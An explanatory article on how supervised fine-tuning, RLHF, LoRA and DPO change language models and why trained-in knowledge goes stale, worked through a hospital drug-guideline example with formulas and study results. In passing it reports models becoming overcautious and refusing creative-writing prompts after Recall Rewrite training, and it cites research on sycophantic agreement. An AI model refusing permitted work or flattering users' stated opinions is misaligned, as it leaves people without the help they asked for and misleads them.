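# Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF for adapting language models to a domain, and why the knowledge they train in goes out of date

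## How a language model is trained and where its knowledge sits

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge body of writing, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Much of this further training uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce answers that score well under a reward learned from people's preferences. Companies and researchers also use both methods to adapt a general model to one field, such as medicine, law or finance.

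*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and training models to follow instructions to two 2022 papers, one by Ouyang and colleagues and one by Wei and colleagues. Ouyang's team at OpenAI applied SFT and then RLHF to the text predictor GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Suppose a clinical guideline lists drug A as the first treatment to try for some condition, and in March its committee replaces drug A with drug B. A hospital wants an assistant that answers its doctors' questions and recommends drug B for this condition. It could have the assistant's model trained further, or it could include the guideline in the model's input each time a doctor asks. Choosing well between the two requires some idea of what training does to a model.

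### Tokens, weights and the training loss

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list of common words, fragments of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six open language models, that list has 250,624 entries for the larger models and 64,256 for the smallest. With a shorter list, the same sentence breaks into more tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts a million tokens at about 555,000 words, so a token is roughly half a word, or slightly more.

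A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest K2-Horizon model has about 1.1 billion of them and the largest about 379 billion. The model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes those lists through a stack of layers, which use the weights to multiply and combine them. It then outputs a probability for every token in its fixed list of tokens, and these probabilities add up to 1. The model uses these next-token probabilities to choose each token it writes.

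Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are. Ordinary text supplies the right answer for free, since the next token is already on the page. Suppose a page reads "the first-line treatment is drug A", and the model, given everything up to "drug", assigns probability $p$ to "A". The loss at that position is $-\log p$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. For a whole text the losses add up:

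$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, so it is maximised.) For each batch of text, the training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then changes the weight slightly in that direction.

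The loss formula has no term for whether a statement is true or when it was written. Suppose ninety training pages complete the same sentence with drug A and ten complete it with drug B. The average loss over those hundred pages is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, whichever drug is currently recommended. A phrase such as "under the revised guideline" earlier on the page can raise the probability of B, because the model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, but a doctor's question seldom contains such a phrase.

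### The order of the training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, developers start with weights that encode nothing and train the model to predict the next token in as much text as they can gather. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and the K2 Team credits this stage with giving a model "most of its knowledge". The result is a base model, which is fluent and broadly informed but a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page might.

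Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which keeps the same loss but uses more carefully chosen text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any intermediate phase between training stages, but notes that the term has no standard definition. Midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. Continued pretraining is a similar stage in which the model gets more next-token training on new raw text after the original pretraining has ended, often from a different organisation. The hospital's supplier could run continued pretraining on medical journals and guidelines, or skip it.

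Post-training is the later training that turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it only to the tokens of the answer, given the prompt. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as bringing out and formatting existing capabilities more than teaching new ones. Reinforcement learning has no fixed target answer. The model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons of answers. When a program can check the result, for instance by running code against its tests, developers can use that check as a verifiable reward instead.

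*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models trained in what had become the usual sequence. After SFT came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the 32-billion-weight model, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

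SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning, but not always. The K2 Team started with reinforcement learning on its largest model, training separate copies for five domains. It then merged the copies into one model and finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens. Since SFT can be this extensive, knowing that a model had SFT is little help in judging how much training it received.

### Behaviour, recall and stored facts

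Further training can change a model's behaviour, its stored facts or its recall, and much of the confusion about fine-tuning comes from not distinguishing the three. Behaviour means the form and tone of the model's answers and the tasks it performs, including whether it answers in a sentence or a page, whether it uses clinical or plain language, and what it refuses to do. Stored facts are those contained in the model's weights, and recall is how reliably the model states them.

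The hospital's assistant could fail in any of these ways. If it says "drug B" but only after four paragraphs of disclaimers, the problem is behaviour. If it correctly completes a passage from the new guideline but says "drug A" when a doctor asks directly, the problem is recall. If its training text ended before March, its weights contain no information about the switch to drug B, and it may say "drug A" in fluent clinical prose.

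Language models can store facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and sampled eight completions. They also tried the same passage with a question at the end. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either version were right. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The model had to pass all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could generate reasoning before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%.

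Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since passing four tests is harder than passing one of two. But the definitions cannot explain why recall varied with how often a page was visited. Among facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and only 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth, using the same test for both. A more serious limit for the hospital is that Calderon and colleagues kept only facts that do not change over time, which excludes facts such as which drug is first-line.

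Training can also improve a model's recall of facts that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on obscure facts that it could not state. They then tested it on facts that involved different kinds of relation and were common in web text, but that it had also failed to state. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same training data raised it to only 0.96%. Since the test facts were not in the fine-tuning data, most of the gain presumably came from facts already in the weights, though better guessing may account for some of it.

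Evidence suggests that post-training can change a model's behaviour while leaving the machinery of factual recall mostly in place. Du and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They copied pieces of the model's internal state from a run on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") into a run on a false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"), and recorded which pieces pushed the model's verdict from false towards true. The resulting maps for the two versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset, but the internal pattern that governs refusals differed between the versions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly reports that post-training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged, but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest components that carry an opinion stated in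 the prompt.

These findings describe where the model stores facts and how it retrieves them, but not which facts it stores. If further training replaced drug A with drug B in the same location, a map of locations would look much the same. Du and colleagues also found that internal states from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse transfer often failed, so post-training had added something.

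The bolder view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects a format. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the claim measurable. They asked how short a program could be and still reach a given score on a task, if it had access to the model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, compared with many gigabytes for the model itself. But the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, not learning new facts. The small size also does not show that adaptation adds no new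 information, since 151 kilobytes can hold about 25,000 words of plain text, enough for a whole clinical guideline.

### Knowledge in the weights and in the prompt

A model can also state a fact because the fact is in its prompt. If the hospital's software pastes the current guideline above the doctor's question, the guideline becomes part of the preceding text $x_{<t}$, and the probability of "B" rises for that one answer. The weights don't change, so a new conversation without the guideline starts from the old probabilities. The necessary text usually fits now, since the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt can run to a million tokens. Knowledge in the weights, called parametric knowledge, needs no document and is available in every conversation. However, changing it takes training or some other alteration of the weights, whereas a member of staff can replace a file in a minute and check the assistant's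 answer against it.

A language model spreads each fact over many weights, and the same weights serve many other facts. A hospital database might keep the first-line drug in one field, which a clerk can overwrite, but the model has no equivalent field. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) places factual knowledge in the MLP layers, large blocks of weights that recur throughout the network, but that location is too broad to show which weights hold a given fact.

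Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They estimated which layers held each fact, then altered the weights of one layer at a time to force a different answer. The estimated location was nearly useless as a guide to where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the fact's estimated location raised that to 94.8%. On average, the edits worked well at almost every layer they tried. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an edit finds and replaces a single record. A more natural interpretation is that several parts of the network contribute to an answer, and a strong enough contribution from one can outweigh the rest. If so,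 a model that has just begun to say "drug B" may still have much of "drug A" in its weights.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Published cutoffs can mean more than one thing. Anthropic lists both a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a training data cutoff, where the text stops. For Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, both fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training text. The model has some text about the five months in between, but not enough for Anthropic to call its knowledge of them reliable.

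If the hospital's model has a cutoff in the December before the switch, its weights contain almost nothing that puts drug B first. It will most likely answer "drug A", with no sign that the guideline has changed. A cutoff in May, two months after the switch, is better, but the model could still answer "drug A" because its training text contains years of pages that recommend drug A and only a few weeks of pages that recommend drug B.

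## How supervised fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a set of example prompts, each paired with the desired answer. To train the switch to drug B into its model, the hospital's supplier would write prompts such as "What is the first-line treatment for this condition?" and answers such as "The first-line treatment is drug B." Most datasets cover far more than one fact. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a well-known set of 1,000 pairs for *LIMA*. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They excluded Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, so that every answer would read like the work of one helpful assistant.

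### The loss, the gradient and the update

Software joins each prompt and its answer into one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The loss is the one from pretraining, restricted to the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. Without it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, part of the training would go into predicting users' questions, and the model might memorise them. The model still uses the prompt to predict the answer, because the prompt is part of the preceding text $x_{<t}$. That text also includes the answer so far, as the expert wrote it, so the model gets no training in how to continue after its own mistakes.

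Take the position just after "The first-line treatment is drug". The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the result is 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, ignoring all other tokens. The expert wrote B, so the loss is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each score rises. For this loss it is the probability minus the target, where the target $y_i$ is 1 for B and 0 for the others:

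$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. With a step of size 1, A's score falls by 0.7, B's rises by 0.8 and C's falls by 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient on the score | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability after one step | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
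| Probability after a second step | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The first step cuts the loss from 1.61 to 0.69. The second step moves B less, because the gradient on B has shrunk to −0.50. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.95, the gradient on it would be only −0.05. Most tokens in a long expert answer are easy to predict, so the largest gradients come from the few that the model gave a low probability, including any that state facts it lacks.

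*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) argues that SFT tends to generalise less well than reinforcement learning because of this weighting. It proposes multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability, which in the example would reduce the push on B from 0.80 to 0.16. This might suit a developer refining skills the model already has, but it is less suited to the hospital's supplier, who is trying to make an unlikely answer likely.

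### Why answers to other prompts move

The worked example changes three scores directly, which no real training run can do. Training can only change the weights, and since all prompts share them, the scores for other prompts change too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the effect, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. If a step of size $\eta$ trains the model to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the log probabilities for another prompt $x'$ change by

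$$\Delta \log P(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient on the scores, which was (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the scores for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. The worked example in effect assumes that $\mathcal{K}$ is zero for every prompt except the one being trained on.

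The supplier wants some of this spillover. A doctor who asks "What should I prescribe first?" should also get drug B, even though those words were not in the training pair. But a question about a related condition, for which drug A is still the first choice, may depend on many of the same weights, so its answer can drift towards B too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that $\mathcal{K}$ stays fairly stable during training while $\mathcal{G}$ changes. If so, the model's state before fine-tuning largely determines which other answers an example will affect. The supplier can counter unwanted drift towards B by adding training pairs in which drug A is the correct answer.

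Real steps are also much smaller and more numerous. Zhou and colleagues used a step size of 0.00001, averaged the gradient over 32 examples for each update, and went through their 1,000 pairs 15 times. Developers call each pass an epoch, and the 15 epochs came to about 470 updates. Loss on held-out text was a poor guide to the quality of the model's answers, so the team saved copies of the model during training and chose one by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. Other projects have used one, three or five epochs.

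### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. This takes a lot of memory, because the training program must store a gradient and some running averages for each weight. It also produces a complete new copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 1.2 terabytes of memory during training and 350 gigabytes of storage for each adapted version.

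LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, U V$$

where $U$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $V$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant. (The usual letters for $U$ and $V$ are B and A, which have nothing to do with the drugs.) The number $r$, called the rank, is small. With a rank of 8, the addition can respond to only eight independent patterns in the layer's input, however large the matrix is.

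A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), $U$ and $V$ together contain $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$, or about 0.4% as many. Training starts with $U$ at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add the product $UV$ into $W_0$, which leaves the model no slower than the original, or keep it as a separate file called an adapter. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 stored this way would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. That makes LoRA attractive to a supplier that must serve many hospitals or issue periodic updates.

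Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, but they applied it only to the attention matrices, which control how information moves between tokens. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, supports the claim that LoRA can match full fine-tuning, under two conditions. LoRA must be applied to all the layers, especially the MLP layers, which researchers usually credit with storing facts, and the adapter must be large enough for the dataset. Learning slowed when the adapter was too small. LoRA also needed a step size about ten times as large as full fine-tuning did, and it used a little over two-thirds as much computation per pass.

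An adapter is unlikely to be too small for a dataset the size of LIMA's. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains roughly one bit of information per token, which gives at most 750,000 bits for LIMA's 750,000 tokens. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, and earlier work estimated that a network can store two bits per weight after long training, or about 6 million bits for this adapter. A guideline would fit many times over. However, a few passes of training may not store a fact even when the adapter has room for it.

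LoRA and full fine-tuning can also produce different models when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that adapters typically use far less than their available rank. LoRA has a reputation for preserving more of a model's existing abilities. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few weights, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of twelve settings. Its advantage over full fine-tuning is less certain. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes earlier results in LoRA's favour to testing only one step size per method, and reports that full fine-tuning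 with a smaller step could beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

### The claim that SFT mostly teaches form

LIMA became famous for how little training it used. In 2023 the leading chatbots had been fine-tuned on very large datasets, and often trained with RLHF as well. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on only their 1,000 pairs, without RLHF, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 pairs. Zhou and colleagues explained the result by proposing that SFT mostly teaches form, an idea they called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

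LIMA's recipe is now out of date. The K2 Team's SFT used 330 billion tokens, about 440,000 times as many as LIMA's. LIMA's explanation has held up better, and later work supports it with other kinds of evidence. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites comparisons of base and fine-tuned models in which fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues measured adaptation by the length of the program it requires. They found a 4,358-bit program, about 545 bytes, that brought the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the base models they tested scored above 30%. A program that small could not teach a model arithmetic, so the base model must already have had the ability.

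LIMA's own test measured which answers people preferred, but people can prefer a wrong answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA pairs and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the LIMA team's instructions for judging, preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

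They also found that the models' format errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew into the thousands. This fits the idea that form takes few examples to teach, but it contradicts the further claim that a small dataset gives the full benefit of SFT. The result doesn't show whether the extra examples created an ability or made an existing one more reliable.

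Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether SFT can teach a model new facts. They collected 100 news events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and fine-tuned the base model on a question and answer about each. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%, but this overstates what it learned, because the test questions were the training prompts. A better test is whether the model can answer questions that use the facts, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, or from 27% to 55% in a copy that had first been trained on multi-step questions. So SFT can put new facts into a model in a form that the model can sometimes use elsewhere, but it did so unreliably even with this small set.

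In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured which combinations of words in a prompt push a model towards its answer, and tracked them during SFT in seven pairings of model and dataset. In roughly the first 1,000 updates, training mostly removed erratic combinations whose effects cancelled out, and few reliable new ones appeared. Further training added more erratic ones, while the gap between training loss and test loss widened. LIMA's run of about 470 updates would fit inside the useful early phase. However, the study judged reliability partly by whether a second, different model relied on the same combination. A fact that only the fine-tuned model had learned could fail that check and still be true, so the result is better evidence about general skills than about drug B.

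### Imitating an expert who knows more

A training answer can contain facts that aren't stored in the model's weights. Suppose the expert writes, "Drug B, because a large trial last year found fewer hospital admissions," and the trial took place after the knowledge cutoff. The model gives those words a low probability, so the loss on them is high. Training can reduce the loss by storing the trial in the weights, or by making the model more likely to mention a recent trial whenever it recommends a drug. The second change lowers the loss on many training answers at once, but when a doctor asks about a drug for which the model has no trial to cite, it may invent one.

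Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this explanation in *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026). They argue that an expert's answer also trains the model in when to answer, how much detail to give and how confident to sound. If the answer includes details the model can't recall, the model learns to guess. To prevent this, they rewrite the training answers to include only details the base model can already recall.

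The Recall Rewrite procedure removes factual claims from training answers if the base model doesn't already seem to know them. The training data was 3,468 prompts with human-written answers from a public dataset, and the base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. GPT-5 mini split the answers into about 64,000 separate claims, of which about 40,000 required factual knowledge. It wrote five questions about each of those 40,000, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the claims passed. GPT-5 mini then removed the rest from the training answers and replaced 302 answers with refusals because too little of them was left. The whole procedure cost about $44.

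Becker and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, for five epochs each. They asked both copies to describe 500 people with Wikipedia pages and 500 varied entities, about half of which had no Wikipedia page. They used other models to check every claim against Wikipedia or Google Search. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other figures.

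| Test | Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| People | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Varied entities | Original | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 76.6% |
| Varied entities | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 84.2% |

The rewritten answers removed most of the false claims about people, but also half of the true ones. Becker and colleagues also report that a score on the same test rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but this score counts a refusal as a perfect answer, and the 252 refusals account for about 50 of the 76.4 points. The share of supported claims is a fairer measure of the answers the model did give.

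The rewritten set included refusals and the original did not, but a further experiment makes it unlikely that learning to refuse from those examples is the full explanation. The team built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied the proportion of factual claims in the other answers that the base model had already learned. When it had learned all of them, the trained model refused 214 of the 500 questions about people, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. When it had learned half, the trained model refused 13 and the share fell to 39.5%. When it had learned none, the trained model refused 4 and the share was 39.1%. Examples of refusal had little effect unless the other answers contained only claims the base model had already learned. The three sets also differed in the average number of claims per answer, and the team ran this experiment on only one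 model.

Training on the base model's own answers is a simpler way to stay within its knowledge, but it did not help because those answers also contained errors. Recall Rewrite improved a second model, OLMo 3 7B, raising the supported share for people from 37.3% to 47.3%. The method had little effect on general ability. The Qwen model's average over four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The model also became too cautious on some prompts, refusing 30 of the 541 in the instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing.

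For the hospital, the larger problem is that the procedure counts a claim as "known" if the model recalls it, whether or not it is true. One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times, so the procedure deleted the correct figure. Likewise, a model with a cutoff before March would keep answering "drug A", so the new guideline's claim about drug B would fail the test and the procedure would replace the expert's answer with a refusal. An older answer recommending drug A would pass unchanged. But if the training prompt included the text of the new guideline, the model would not have to recall the fact, and "drug B" could stay in the answer.

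## How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a model

In RLHF, people compare answers that the model has written, instead of writing answers for it to imitate. Comparing is usually less work than writing. A doctor with no time to draft a page on the new guideline can still read two drafts and pick the better one. Because the model writes the answers, training also puts less pressure on it to imitate details it cannot recall. However, RLHF can only work with answers the model produces, which matters a great deal for drug B.

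### From comparisons to a reward

To train InstructGPT, the best-known example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because a reward model scored the answers.

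Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so supplied six to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of next-token probabilities. InstructGPT's had 6 billion weights. To learn scores from comparisons, it needs a rule that connects the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

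$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the rater preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the answer that recommends drug B, the best-fitting gap is about 1. The gap would be the same if they preferred that answer because it was shorter, since the formula uses only which answer each rater preferred.

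Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the scores reflected only the tastes of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's preferences, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so the scores carried over to new raters fairly well.

### Maximising reward minus a KL penalty

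The model then trains to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For a prompt $x$, it maximises

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y P(y \mid x) \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities $P$ have moved from those of a reference model, $P_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies.

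This objective has an exact solution:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. $P^*$ is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $P$ and $P^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $P$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $P$ matches $P^*$ and the divergence is zero.

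The new probability of an answer is therefore its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and the reward is 1 for the answer "drug B" and 0 for every other answer. The multiplier for B is $e^5$, or about 148, and the multiplier for the others is 1. If B starts at 0.05, its value before rescaling is $0.05 \times 148 = 7.4$, and the other answers still total 0.95. B's new probability is $7.4 / (7.4 + 0.95)$, or about 0.89.

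| Probability of B before training | Probability of B at the optimum | Chance that 16 samples taken before training include B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.0016% |

In the first row, B's probability stops at 0.89, even though every mention of B earns a full point, because beyond that the KL penalty grows faster than the reward. Raising the probability to 1 would give a KL divergence of $\log 20$, or 3.0, which at $\beta = 0.2$ takes 0.60 off the reward and leaves 0.40. Stopping at 0.89 leaves 0.42. In the last row, raising the probability to 1 would add a penalty of $0.2 \times \log 1{,}000{,}000$, or 2.8 points, to gain one point.

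With a smaller penalty, such as $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier would be about 485 million, and even the one-in-a-million answer would end up with a probability above 0.99. But the formula describes the best possible model for a given $\beta$, and training can only approach it by sampling answers and scoring them. If training draws sixteen samples at a time, the one-in-a-million answer would appear in about one batch in 62,500. Training can't reward that answer until it is sampled, however small the penalty.

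So reinforcement learning can make an answer that the model sometimes gives more common, but it can hardly supply one that the model never gives. If the hospital's drug B is an old second-line treatment, a model with a cutoff before the switch may well recommend it one time in twenty, and rewarding B would make it the usual answer. The new information would come from marking individual answers right or wrong, so the model would not need to have learned about the guideline's revision beforehand. If B reached the market after the cutoff, the model has almost no chance of producing its name, so sampling would almost never yield a correct answer to reward.

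### PPO, GRPO and DPO

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward at each point in the answer. The difference between the actual and expected reward is the advantage. PPO makes tokens that led to a positive advantage more likely and those that led to a negative one less likely. It also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. The model then samples new answers.

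The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more, so most of that gain must have been in behaviour. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models still made up facts on other tasks and accepted false premises in questions.

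Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, removes the value model. That saves a lot of memory because, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, the value model is typically as large as the model in training. Instead, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

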